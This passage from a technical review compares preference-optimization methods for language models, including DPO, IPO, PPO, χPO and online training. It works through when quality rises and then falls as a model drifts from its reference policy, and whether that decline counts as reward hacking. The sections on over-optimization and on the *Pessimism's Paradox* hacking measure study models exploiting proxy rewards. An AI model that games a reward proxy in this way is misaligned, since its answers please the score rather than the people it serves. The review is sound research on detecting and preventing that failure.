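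Nguyen and colleagues used a gold model as judge, but they measured win rate rather than average gold reward, and the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose the rival answers all have a gold reward of 0, and so do the tuned model's answers at first. Further training then raises 40 percent of the tuned model's answers to 5 and lowers the other 60 percent to −2. The average gold reward rises from 0 to 0.8, but the win rate under the Bradley-Terry formula falls from 50 to 47 percent. Such a lopsided change may be rare, but it means that win rate and gold reward needn't peak at exactly the same KL. This matters when comparing DPO curves with the PPO curves of Gao and colleagues.

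The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of method. In another test, Nguyen and colleagues trained models on Anthropic-HH and evaluated them with both a reward model and GPT-4. With the reward model as judge, DPO with a length penalty won 83.9 percent of its comparisons and plain DPO won 81.8 percent. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO with a length penalty won only 58.0 percent, while plain DPO won 71.1 percent. A curve drawn with one judge might therefore peak in a different place from a curve drawn with the other.

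### Curves from newer methods

In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) compared win rate against KL for DPO and several variants. They trained Gemma-2 2B on Anthropic-HH with four values of β between 0.01 and 0.5, and used PairRM, a model that compares pairs of answers, as the judge. Their method, ε-DPO, raises or lowers β for each pair according to whether a small change in β would separate the two answers more clearly. Its best win rate was higher than DPO's. TR-DPO, which updates the reference policy during training, reached higher KLs but had a lower win rate than ε-DPO at the same KL.

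Four values of β are enough to rank the methods but hardly enough to locate a peak. Lee and colleagues describe humped curves as common among DAAs, but they base this on the 2024 Pythia results, so their description is not independent confirmation.

SimPO removes the reference policy from the loss, so nothing in the loss directly limits how far the model moves from its starting point. Its reward is β times the average log-probability per token, and the preferred answer's reward must exceed the other's by a fixed margin. Wu and colleagues introduced AlphaDPO, which adjusts the margin for each pair according to how far the model has already moved from the reference policy on those two answers. They evaluated both methods at four checkpoints. AlphaDPO's win rate fell as KL grew, but they call the decline "relatively modest".

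That result is hard to compare with the others. During training, Wu and colleagues measure KL on the preferred and rejected answers in the dataset, and they don't specify a different measure for the plot of win rate against KL. If the plot uses the same measure, its horizontal axis isn't reverse KL. Also, a modest decline over four checkpoints could mean that the method is robust, or only that training stopped soon after the peak.

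### Overfitting or over-optimization?

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* argues that DPO declines for a different reason than PPO does. In reinforcement learning, the policy explores and finds answers that the reward model overrates. DPO has no reward model to score new answers, and the paper attributes its decline to overfitting, which means that the model fits its training data so closely that it does worse on other prompts.

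Overfitting explains the Pythia results poorly. It usually comes from training repeatedly on the same examples, and a quarter of the way through the first epoch the model had not yet trained on any pair twice. Ordinary overfitting also raises the loss on held-out data, but in those experiments the loss had no clear relation to the win rate. Any overfitting here is therefore of a kind that held-out loss does not detect.

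Rafailov and colleagues defend the term "over-optimization" mainly by analogy. As KL grows, quality rises and then falls just as it does under PPO, the same formula fits, and the effect is stronger in smaller models. They also argue that a DAA's policy follows directly from its implicit reward, so any error in that reward on unfamiliar answers becomes an error in the policy. They concede that "reward hacking" is not well defined for DAAs and that the causes may differ from those under PPO. They describe overfitting as the form that over-optimization takes in supervised learning, which would make the two terms compatible.

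The analogy with PPO is weakest at the proxy. PPO's reward model stays fixed during a run, so one can watch its score rise while gold reward falls, but a DAA's implicit reward changes with every update. Averaged over the model's own answers, the implicit reward equals β times the KL by definition, so at a fixed β it rises whenever KL does, whether the answers are getting better or worse. Its rise is therefore not evidence of exploitation. Calling the decline reward hacking would require separate evidence that the tuned model favors answers its implicit reward overrates. The experiments do support the weaker claim of over-optimization, which is only that further training lowers quality.

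Researchers mostly use "over-optimization" as Rafailov and colleagues do. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, classes DPO's decline at high KL as reward over-optimization. But some researchers use the term more broadly. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, apply it to DPO and SimPO. They treat a fall in the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answers as a common form of over-optimization, but note that developers still use these methods successfully and that answers often improve while those probabilities fall. A model can therefore over-optimize in this broader sense before its quality peaks.

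## How can a method with no reward model exploit anything?

The DPO and IPO losses depend only on how the probabilities of the two answers in each preference pair have changed relative to each other, so a model can shift probability to answers outside the dataset without increasing the loss. Whether those answers are good depends on how the network generalizes, and the dataset has no labels for them to correct bad generalization. This differs from PPO, which finds flaws in a score by trial and error.

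### One pair, two policies

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, y₁, y₂ and y₃. The dataset contains one pair for this prompt, in which y₁ is preferred to y₂, so y₃ does not appear in the data for it. As before, the log-ratio gap is the log-ratio of y₁ minus that of y₂.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | Log-ratio gap | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
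| Policy A | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 2.20 | 0.33 |
| Policy B | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.79 |

Both tuned policies make y₁ nine times as likely as y₂, so they have the same loss. At β = 1, the DPO loss is 0.105 for each. At β = 0.455, the IPO loss is zero for each, so IPO's finite target doesn't rule out policy B either.

Under policy B, the implicit reward of y₃ exceeds that of y₁ by 3.8β. At β = 1, this implies that y₃ would beat y₁ 98 percent of the time, although nobody ever compared them. If the gold rewards of y₁, y₂ and y₃ are 1, 0 and −1, the average gold reward is 0.35 for the reference policy, 0.71 for policy A and −0.81 for policy B. If the gold reward of y₃ is 2 instead, the averages are 0.65, 1.01 and 1.89, so policy B has the highest.

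Rafailov and colleagues state the general result in their 2024 paper. They write each comparison as a vector with one entry per possible prompt-answer pair, which is +1 for the winner, −1 for the loser and 0 everywhere else. These vectors are the rows of a matrix Q, and the loss depends on the policy only through Q · (log π − log π_ref). Adding any vector u from the null space of Q (so that Qu = 0) to log π therefore leaves the loss unchanged.

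Their proposition is that if the null space contains a nonzero vector u that changes only listed answers, and every prompt has at least one unlisted answer, then the loss has infinitely many minima that give probability to unlisted answers. The proof lowers the probability of some listed answers along u and gives the freed probability to unlisted ones, for which every entry of Q is zero.

The first condition is easier to meet than Rafailov and colleagues suggest, because subtracting the same constant from the log-probabilities of all the listed answers to a prompt always gives Qu = 0, with or without contradictory labels. They call this condition the harder one and satisfy it with two contradictory labels, one saying that y₁ beats y₂ and one the reverse. Contradictory labels matter instead because the DPO loss has no minimum at any finite gap without them.

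They also tested whether training moves probability this way in a toy environment, a tree with three choices at each of three steps. This gives 27 possible sequences, few enough to track every probability exactly. They first trained a small recurrent network on three demonstration sequences, then applied DPO, IPO or SLiC to a single preference between two of those sequences, with β at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

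Under all three losses, a substantial share of the probability moved to sequences outside the data, mostly to a few of them, and the sequences in the data could lose much of their probability. Repeated DPO runs with the same settings distributed the probability differently, as expected if the loss doesn't determine where it goes. The toy experiment used only one preference, far less data than any developer would use. It also had no gold reward, so it shows that probability moves outside the data but not that quality falls.

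Rafailov and colleagues suggest, but do not test, a reason why the drift might favor overrated answers instead of being random. One can read a DAA-trained model's score for each next token as an estimate of the reward still to come. That estimate depends on the model's own estimates for all possible continuations, including those that never occur in the data. With a small β, the largest of these estimates dominates, so a single continuation that the model wrongly rates highly can raise the probability of every token leading up to it. A similar failure is well known in reinforcement learning from fixed datasets.

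### Why the built-in KL control fails

DPO comes from an objective with a KL penalty, so one might expect the penalty to prevent this drift. Nguyen and colleagues explain why it stops working once the model has moved. Write ρ for the log-ratio gap of a pair and f for the loss function. Near the start of training, where ρ is close to 0,

E[f(βρ)] ≈ f(0) + β f′(0) · E[ρ] + ½β² f″(0) · E[ρ²].

For DPO, f′(0) = −½ and f″(0) = ¼. The term in ρ pushes the gap wider and the term in ρ² limits it, so the squared term has to serve as a KL penalty.

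It does so only if the answers come from the model being trained. Let a(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), and suppose that both answers in each pair are independent samples from some distribution μ. The gradient of E[½ρ²] is then

2 · E_μ[(a − ā) ∇log π], where ā is the average of a under μ.

If μ is the current model π, the term with ā vanishes because the average of ∇log π under π is zero, and the rest is twice the gradient of the KL. If μ is the reference policy, ā is minus the forward KL, and the gradient has two faults. First, an answer that the reference policy rarely produces gets little weight, even if the tuned model now produces it constantly. Second, the gradient pulls the log-ratios of listed answers toward their average rather than toward zero, so if every listed answer has become a hundred times less likely, the squared term for those pairs is zero.

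Nguyen and colleagues emphasize the part of the gradient that contains the forward KL. On its own, this part would lower the probability of both answers in a pair, more strongly the further the model has moved, but the rest of the gradient cancels this effect on average. I would describe the result as a lack of restraint rather than a net push away from the data.

They measured the failure in a problem with four answers, whose reference probabilities were 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and whose rewards were 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. At β near 1, where the optimal policy is close to the reference, the squared term's gradient pointed in nearly the same direction as the KL gradient. As β shrank toward 0.05, where the optimal policy almost always gives the second answer, the agreement between the two gradients fell quickly and could become negative. Reducing the squared term, which is supposed to keep the policy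 close to the reference, would then increase the KL divergence.

The importance weights in IS-DPO are meant to correct this. Multiplying each pair's update by the two probability ratios π/π_ref turns an average over the reference policy's answers into an average over the tuned model's. In the four-answer problem, the weighted gradient stayed close to the KL gradient at every β. This fits the earlier finding that IS-DPO avoided DPO's decline on Reddit summaries.

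However, the weights can't recover probability that the model has already moved elsewhere. For policy A in the example above, the weight is 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. For policy B it is 0.2 × 0.022, or about 0.004, so training on that pair almost stops and leaves the model where it is. The correction is exact only if the dataset could contain every answer the tuned model produces and the weights are uncapped. Nguyen and colleagues cap them to limit their variance.

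### Near-certain preferences and degenerate optima

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed IPO for pairs in which one answer always wins. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so every preference in them looks that certain. If people prefer y₁ to y₂ 60 percent of the time, the correct log-ratio gap at β = 0.1 is log(0.6/0.4)/0.1, or about 4 nats. But with a single label for the pair, the DPO loss keeps falling however wide the gap becomes.

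In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) worked out which policies minimize the DPO loss, assuming that no answer appears in more than one pair and that the model can set each answer's probability independently. A policy reaches the minimum, in the limit, if every losing answer's probability goes to zero and every winning answer keeps some probability, however small. This includes a policy that gives each winning answer a probability of 10⁻³⁰ and puts nearly all the rest on text that appears in none of the pairs. The result holds for every positive β, which affects how fast training approaches such a policy but not where it ends up.

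Real training stops long before the limit. Kruzhilov models this by assuming that updates on a pair become negligible once the slope of the loss falls below some tolerance τ. The gap then stops growing at

log(β/τ − 1)/β, for β above 2τ.

In this model the final gap is finite, but its size depends on τ, which stands for noise, learning-rate decay and the length of training. The gap stays finite because training stops, not because a penalty balances the reward.

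An explicit reward model gives finite scores, so it avoids the infinite gap. Fisch and colleagues therefore train the policy so that its implicit reward gaps match those of a separate reward model. They tested this on Reddit summaries, with training pairs selected to favor longer or shorter answers. When the shorter answer won at least half of the pairs, all the versions that used a reward model this way beat DPO and IPO.

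On dialogue data without this bias, a version with five reward models won 49.7 percent of direct comparisons with DPO and lost 46.9 percent. The difference would probably be larger if ordinary DPO runs regularly reached degenerate policies. In the summarization experiments, Fisch and colleagues used a validation set to choose among policies, which helps to avoid the worst ones.

They also analyze a case that shows where the probability might go. Their "bag-of-words" model draws each word independently, so only word counts matter. Suppose the vocabulary is "the", "cat", "dog" and "sat", all equally likely at first, and that "the cat sat" is preferred to "the dog sat". The two differ in only one word, so training raises the score of "cat" and lowers that of "dog".

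| Log-ratio gap | "the cat sat" | "the dog sat" | "cat cat cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 1.4 | 0.022 | 0.005 | 0.088 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.0002 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.000005 | 0.75 |

The preferred sentence becomes more likely at first, then less likely than it was at the start, while the training loss falls throughout. Most of the probability ends up on a sentence that only repeats what distinguished the preferred sentence from the rejected one. Fisch and colleagues prove that this happens faster when the two sentences are similar. The example draws each word independently, which language models don't do, so it illustrates a mechanism but doesn't predict what DPO-trained models will write.

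### Why falling probabilities can accompany better answers

The probability of the preferred answer can fall even as the model improves. If both answers in the pair are mediocre, a better model should rarely produce either. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) explains how DPO can find a better answer that no labeler saw.

Their explanation relies on features that answers share. In a three-answer example like theirs, the features are (1, 0) for a good answer, (½, ½) for a fair one and (0, 1) for a poor one, and the reference policy gives each answer a probability of one third. Suppose the only preference label is for the fair answer over the poor one. Training raises the weight of the first feature and lowers that of the second. When the log-ratio gap between the fair and poor answers reaches 1 nat, the probabilities are 0.67 for the good answer, 0.24 for the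 fair one and 0.09 for the poor one. Both answers in the label have lost probability, but quality has risen because that probability went to the good answer.

The "cat cat cat" example works the same way, except that the difference between winner and loser is a poor guide to what makes an answer good. If each answer has its own independent parameter, nothing directs the freed probability toward the good answer, and Song and colleagues show that DPO can then raise the probability of a bad one. This kind of extrapolation could produce a hump-shaped curve if the direction is right for small changes and wrong for large ones, but nobody has isolated it as the cause in a language model.

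Rafailov and colleagues give another reason to expect probabilities to fall. If the preferred answers resemble the reference policy's samples, their average log-ratio is roughly minus the forward KL, as explained earlier. The average then starts at zero and falls whichever way the model moves.

To find out whether the fall hurts performance, Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rate against the square root of this estimated forward KL for held-out preferred answers. Win rate rose and then fell, as it does against reverse KL. The preferred answers were losing probability both while the model was improving and while it was getting worse, so a developer can't tell the two stages apart by checking whether that probability is falling. The size of the fall might help, but the developer would first need win rates to know how large a fall marks the point where the model starts getting worse.

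### Coverage theory

How much harm the drift can do depends on how well the dataset covers the answers a tuned model might give. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) noted that the original DPO paper leaves out how the answers in the dataset were generated, although this affects whether training reaches the right policy. Song and colleagues built on this point to compare DPO with penalized reinforcement learning.

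They call coverage global if, for some fixed C, no policy the model could represent makes any answer more than C times as likely as the reference policy does. With global coverage, an implicit reward that is accurate on the reference policy's answers guarantees a good policy, with a shortfall proportional to C times the root-mean-square error. For the case without global coverage, they construct policies whose KL-penalized objective is minus infinity even though the implicit reward is almost right on every answer the reference policy produces.

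Suppose the reference policy produces only y₁ and y₂, and DPO sets the implicit reward of both too low by 0.1. At β = 0.1, each then has e⁻¹ times its correct probability. Their probabilities add up to 0.37, so the remaining 0.63 goes to y₃, which the reference policy never produces, and the KL is infinite. A real language model gives every text some probability, so the KL would be finite. But if the reference probability of y₃ were 10⁻³⁰, the KL would still be at least 43 nats. A similar result has been proved for IPO.

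Penalized reinforcement learning doesn't have this problem as long as its reward model's scores stay between −R and R. Its optimal policy does at least as well on the penalized objective as the reference policy, whose penalty is zero. So β times the KL can't exceed the gain in reward, which is at most 2R, and the KL is at most 2R/β. Coverage then matters only for policies within that KL of the reference. With scores between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20 nats. This bound is loose, because a policy within 20 nats can still make some answers far more likely than the reference does. It also doesn't apply to runs without a penalty, including most of Gao and colleagues' PPO runs.

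If the missing restraint is the problem, restoring it should help. Song and colleagues tested this with HyPO, which adds a KL penalty to the DPO loss and measures it on fresh samples from the model. These samples need no labels or reward model. The researchers trained Pythia models on Reddit summaries with three random seeds, and GPT-4 judged the results.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL (nats) |
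|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO reached higher win rates than DPO with a KL that was 40 and 29 percent lower, so DPO's higher KL apparently did not improve its answers. The gain for the smaller model is less certain because win rates varied by about 2.5 points between seeds. HyPO still did worse than PPO had in an earlier study with a similar setup.

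Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that a KL penalty is too weak and replace it with one that combines KL and chi-squared divergence. This changes only one function in the DPO loss, replacing log(π/π_ref) with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref). Their method, χPO, also clips extreme differences between the function's values for the two answers.

With the added term, the two policies in the first example have different losses. At β = 1, the χPO loss is 0.022 for policy A and 0.089 for policy B, because a large ratio between two tiny probabilities now counts for less. The solution is still not unique. A policy that gives y₃ a probability of 0.90 can match policy A's loss if it makes y₁ about 36 times as likely as y₂, instead of nine times.

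The larger benefit is a tighter limit on how far any answer's probability can rise. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can multiply an answer's probability by up to about exp(R/β). Under the combined penalty, the limit is about 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the two limits are about 22,000 and 11.

Huang and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons χPO needs to nearly match a given policy grows with that policy's own coverage coefficient, which is the average of π/π_ref over its answers. For policy A this is 1.6. Guarantees for DPO depend on the largest coefficient of any policy the model could represent. In the three-answer example, the largest is 10, for a policy that always returns y₃. For a language model, it is extremely large. *SquareχPO* (2025), which extends the method to private and corrupted labels, attributes the better guarantee to the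 pessimism that the added term introduces.

Huang and colleagues conclude from this that over-optimization in DPO comes partly from the algorithm and not only from a shortage of data. The guarantee assumes that the model can represent the optimal policy and that implicit rewards are bounded, and they don't know how to choose the best β from data.

In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, χPO avoided the decline on summaries. On two chat benchmarks, it beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2, 6.9 to 5.8 percent, but lost on MT-Bench, 5.09 to 5.39. Preventing the drift doesn't by itself make a model better than one trained with DPO and stopped in time.

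### When DPO and penalized reinforcement learning agree

In theory, DPO and penalized PPO have the same optimum. Song and colleagues point out that this holds only if the implicit reward is right for every possible answer, which no finite dataset can ensure. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) claim in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods optimize the same objective only if the optimal policy of penalized reinforcement learning gives each preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one.

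The optimal policy can still favor the rejected answer if the reference policy strongly favors it. Suppose the reference policy makes the rejected answer 100 times as likely as the preferred one, the preferred answer's true reward is higher by 1, and β = 0.5. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by e², or about 7.4, so it still produces the rejected answer about 13.5 times as often as the preferred one.

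But DPO has the same target. With unlimited labels, its loss is lowest when the log-ratio gap equals the reward difference divided by β, which again leaves the rejected answer 13.5 times as likely. The paper's equations imply this too, so the condition doesn't distinguish the two methods when data are unlimited. The methods differ when labels are few, because DPO can then push the gap far past its target, while a reward model with bounded scores cannot.

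Yang and colleagues are right that the DPO loss measures progress relative to the reference policy. If training reduces the odds against the preferred answer from 100:1 to 20:1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.37, although the model still nearly always chooses the rejected answer. The training signal from this pair also weakens, falling to about a fifth of its initial strength by the time the two answers are equally likely.

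PPO's failures, by contrast, start from errors in a score it can query. In the three-answer example, a reward model would give y₃ some score, right or wrong, and the KL penalty would be 1.46β larger for policy B than for policy A. Policy B would have a higher PPO objective only if the reward model scored y₃ more than 1.8β above the average score of y₁ and y₂, weighted nine to one. Under DPO, policy B can arise without an error in any separate score.

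PPO's updates can raise the probability of answers it hasn't yet sampled, but once such an answer becomes common, PPO samples it, the reward model scores it, and a low score reduces its probability. Offline DPO never samples from the model it is training, so if it makes bad answers common, only a preference pair in its dataset that resembles them can reduce their probability.

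## Which method gives better answers at the same KL?

At the same KL and with the same loss, training on fresh answers from the current model generally works better than training on a fixed dataset. It is less clear whether DPO or PPO is better. DPO did better in an early comparison on film reviews, but the PPO runs in that test fell short of their own optimum. At a KL of a few nats, best-of-n is almost unbeatable when answers are evaluated with the same score used to select them, but there is little evidence on how it compares under any other measure.

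A comparison of DPO with PPO mixes two choices that experiments can separate, the loss and the source of the training answers. The DPO and IPO losses widen the probability gap between two answers, while PPO raises or lowers the probability of each answer according to its reward. DPO and IPO can also run online, where the current model writes two answers to each prompt and a reward model picks the preferred one.

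### DPO and PPO on film reviews

In their 2023 paper on DPO, Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on a task where they knew the true reward. GPT-2-large continued the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier scored how positive the continuations were. The same classifier labeled the preference pairs, so it could serve as an exact gold reward.

"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" compared DPO with PPO on a sentiment task where a classifier supplied the true reward. DPO earned more true reward than PPO at every KL. The PPO runs used four KL targets between 3 and 12, and the DPO runs used four values of β between 0.05 and 5. Some PPO runs used a reward model trained on the preference pairs and others used the classifier itself, but DPO did better than both.

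DPO's lead in that last result shows that PPO fell short of its optimum in training. When PPO trains on the true reward with a KL penalty, its optimum is the tilted policy, which earns the most true reward possible at its KL. Over-optimization can't explain DPO's lead, because a run that trains on the true reward has no proxy error to exploit.

Rafailov and colleagues tried to give PPO a fair chance by testing both an off-the-shelf version and a modified one with normalized rewards and further tuning. So the experiment is good evidence that PPO was hard to train well in 2023, but weak evidence about what a well-trained PPO model would achieve. The task probably also suited DPO. Positive wording is a simple property that varies across almost all reviews, so a model can learn it from a fixed set of pairs and apply it to new text.

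### Summaries and dialogue without a KL scale

The paper's other tests don't plot results against KL. When the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J was used to summarize Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones about 61 percent of the time and PPO's 57 percent. Both figures are for temperature 0, at which the model always picks the most probable next token.

In direct comparisons between DPO at temperature 0.25 and PPO at temperature 0, the winner depended on the judge. Across 272 responses, people preferred DPO 58 percent of the time. GPT-4 preferred DPO 54 percent of the time when the prompt also asked which summary was more concise, but 47 percent with a simpler prompt.

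PPO was again a weak baseline. People preferred summaries from the supervised model, before any preference tuning, to PPO's summaries 43 percent of the time. PPO was also very sensitive to temperature, and its summaries at temperature 1 won only 17 percent of comparisons with its summaries at temperature 0. Its win rate at temperature 0 therefore can't be paired with a KL measured at temperature 1.

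According to Tang and colleagues, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied the gap between DPO and PPO, focusing on improving PPO's implementation. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) lists that study among those in which online methods outperform purely offline ones.

### Three online methods compared

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, compared PPO with an online version of DPO and with their own method, P3O. PPO measures each answer's reward against a learned estimate of the expected reward for that prompt. P3O samples two answers and uses the difference between their rewards. Adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt therefore doesn't affect P3O, but it can change PPO's updates.

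On Reddit summaries, online DPO had a 25 percent higher KL than P3O at the same proxy reward. This comparison doesn't involve PPO or ordinary offline DPO. On dialogue from Anthropic-HH, the checkpoints with the highest reward had these averages:

| Model | Proxy reward | KL (nats) | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −1.195 | 0 | 113 |
| PPO | −0.613 | 7.0 | 109 |
| P3O | −0.302 | 9.8 | 80 |
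| Online DPO | −0.298 | 12.0 | 89 |

Online DPO used 22 percent more KL than P3O to reach almost the same reward. It won 49.5 percent of direct comparisons with P3O when judged by proxy reward, but 45.4 percent when judged by GPT-4. The extra KL seems to have come from changes that did not raise the proxy reward and may have made the answers slightly worse.

Wu and colleagues also describe online DPO as less KL-efficient than PPO, but in the dialogue results the ranking depends on the measure. PPO gained 0.083 in reward per nat, compared with 0.075 for online DPO. Since reward often rises more slowly at higher KL, this measure favors the run that ended at a lower KL. Dividing by √KL instead reverses the order, with 0.22 for PPO and 0.26 for online DPO.

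Wu and colleagues tried five learning rates and used the one that worked best for PPO for all three methods, which favored PPO. A more serious limitation is that their frontiers show proxy reward. A method that gets more proxy reward at a given KL may be giving better answers, or it may be exploiting the reward model more efficiently. Only the GPT-4 comparisons can distinguish between these explanations, and they cover one checkpoint per method.

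### The same loss, online and offline

Tang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether fresh answers help at equal KL. They used the IPO loss for both online and offline runs, so the runs differed mainly in where the training answers came from.

The preference data covered four tasks: Reddit summaries, helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue, and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two models. An 11-billion-parameter gold preference model relabeled all the pairs. In the offline runs, a 770-million-parameter policy trained directly on these pairs. In the online runs, a proxy preference model of the same size first trained on them, then labeled fresh pairs of answers from the policy. Both methods therefore relied on the same gold labels and no others.

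The gold model also judged the results, comparing each policy's answers on 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed, strong opponent trained online using the gold model.

On all four tasks, quality rose and then fell as KL increased, for both online and offline runs. The online runs were generally better at equal KL and peaked higher on every task. The gap was larger on summaries and helpful dialogue than on the other two tasks. The paper shows these curves only in charts, so the ranking is better supported than the exact KL at which quality peaked.

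The online method here was IPO, so the experiment doesn't show that PPO beats DPO. Tang and colleagues left PPO out because they saw no clear way to train it offline.

Pooling runs with many settings favored the offline side, so its lower frontier strengthens the evidence for online training. But the single online setting came partly from earlier work that had tuned it extensively on summaries, one of the two tasks where online training had the larger lead.

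### What fresh answers contribute

The online advantage may come from more varied data, since an online run trains on answers from a series of improving policies. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and then trained offline on them. Keeping the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because the same starting model receives the same batches.

They then shuffled the pairs, so the model trained on the same data but no longer on its own latest answers. The shuffled runs did little better than ordinary offline runs, except on Chatbot Arena, where they came much closer to the online result. So variety alone doesn't explain most of the gap. The timing doesn't have to be exact, though, since a little shuffling did no harm and performance dropped only with heavier shuffling.

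To test whether poor answers in the original dataset were limiting offline training, Tang and colleagues had the final online policy write both answers in each pair and the gold model label them. Offline training on these pairs barely improved on the reference policy, although the policy that wrote the answers had a very high win rate.

Pairing answers from an early stage of online training with answers from the final stage did not help either, which suggests that the problem was not just that two answers from the same strong policy are too similar to learn much from. Pairs with at least one answer from the reference policy worked better, about as well as the original data. Offline training therefore seems to depend on answers that the model might produce at the start of training.

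A third test used the policies as classifiers to rank the dataset's pairs. The offline policies ranked 60 to 70 percent correctly and the online policies fewer than half, yet the online policies wrote better answers. Among the offline runs, ranking accuracy had little correlation with win rate, as in the Pythia experiments on DAAs.

The proxy preference model was more accurate than the policies, with 70 to 90 percent accuracy on its training data. Online training may work better partly because this more accurate model labels its pairs. The proxy became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the original data, which Tang and colleagues think partly explains over-optimization.

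They also tried a simpler loss, which only makes the winner of each pair more probable. Online training still had an advantage except on Chatbot Arena. With this loss, however, training on the shuffled data closely matched online training over the KL range the runs reached. The timing of the data therefore seems to matter mainly for losses like IPO, which depend on the gap between two answers.

With the same proxy model, increasing the policy to 3 and 11 billion parameters shrank the gap between online and offline training only slowly and did not close it. The 3-billion-parameter policy had a higher peak than the original policy, at a similar KL. However, each size has its own reference policy, so equal KLs may not mean the same amount of change.

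### A second test with one loss

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* notes that a reward model contains no information about preferences beyond what is in its training pairs, and that sampling from the policy adds none. The paper proves that online and offline training have the same optimum if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions. The main result assumes exact optimization, and the version for DPO also requires that the policy class contain the best possible policy.

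In practice the results differed. The experimenters trained Pythia models on Reddit summaries and used the DPO loss throughout. For online training, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the highest and lowest became the training pair. These are the percentages of comparisons with human-written summaries that each model won, with GPT-4o as judge and three random seeds:

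| Training | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | not tested |
| Online DPO from the reference policy | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Online DPO from the reference policy beat offline DPO by about six points at both sizes, with the same number of updates. The gain can't come from new human labels, because the reward model was trained on the same preferences as the offline run.

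*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* attributes the gain to the fact that, for many tasks, judging an answer is easier than writing one, so the reward model has a simpler rule to learn. Online training then only has to search policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas offline DPO searches a much larger set with the same data. The researchers tested several other explanations, including better control of distance from the reference policy, and concluded that none was sufficient alone.

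These results support Tang and colleagues' ranking, but they don't compare the methods at equal KL. The online runs may also have benefited from pairing the best and worst of 25 summaries, which gives a sharper contrast than an ordinary preference pair.

### DPO followed by online training

The last row of the table shows that online training can further improve a model already trained with offline DPO. The gain was 9.6 points for the smaller model and 4.5 for the larger one. For the larger model, however, starting online training directly from the reference policy did slightly better.

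These runs penalized distance from the DPO model rather than from the original reference policy. The penalty can therefore understate how far a model has moved from the reference policy, and the model's KL would have to be measured from that policy before it could be compared with the others.

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) conclude that a more cautious DPO stage, meaning one with a larger β, makes the later online stage more vulnerable to reward hacking. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO at three values of β, then trained each version online against three small reward models, with accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems as the gold measure. Their measure of accumulated reward hacking rose from 31 at β = 0.31 to 43 at β = 1 and 146 at β = 2.38.

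The evidence for this is weak. Three results would fall in a predicted order by chance one time in six. β also sets the strength of the penalty during online training, so varying it changes both stages at once.

The hacking measure is doubtful too. It divides the proxy reward and the accuracy by their starting values, subtracts the second result from the first, and adds up only the positive differences. The difference was mostly negative, and in one run it fell to about −3 million. The formula would give a value that extreme if accuracy started at zero and was later about 36 percent.

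Sahoo and colleagues' explanation has similar problems. They argue that a larger β makes a model's answers less varied, but the proof in their appendix shows the opposite for DPO's ideal solution, and the measured variety was almost the same at all three values of β. The experiment therefore gives little reason to avoid a cautious DPO stage.

### Penalized reinforcement learning on the same task as the DAAs

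The 2024 experiments on DAAs by Rafailov and colleagues can be roughly compared with reinforcement learning runs in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025). Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia models of the same three sizes on the same summarization task and followed the earlier protocol closely. They used RLOO instead of PPO. RLOO is a simpler algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of other answers to the same prompt.

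With a KL penalty of 0.05, training stayed stable for about one pass through the data. KL rose quickly at first and then slowly, and the largest model remained fairly close to its reference policy. But in the DAA experiments, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs with a small β peaked after about a quarter of the data.

This comparison suggests that a penalty measured on the model's own answers makes it easier to keep KL below the peak. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning peaks at a higher KL. The RLOO runs may have avoided over-optimization because the penalty stopped them before the peak, and they did over-optimize when the penalty was weaker. The judges also differed, and each RLOO setting was run with only one random seed.

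Çağatan and Akgün also replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for varied answers. In those runs, the 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimized severely at KLs that the smaller and larger models reached without collapsing. This odd ordering may be due to the use of a single seed, but it is still a reason not to assume that a given KL is equally safe for every model.

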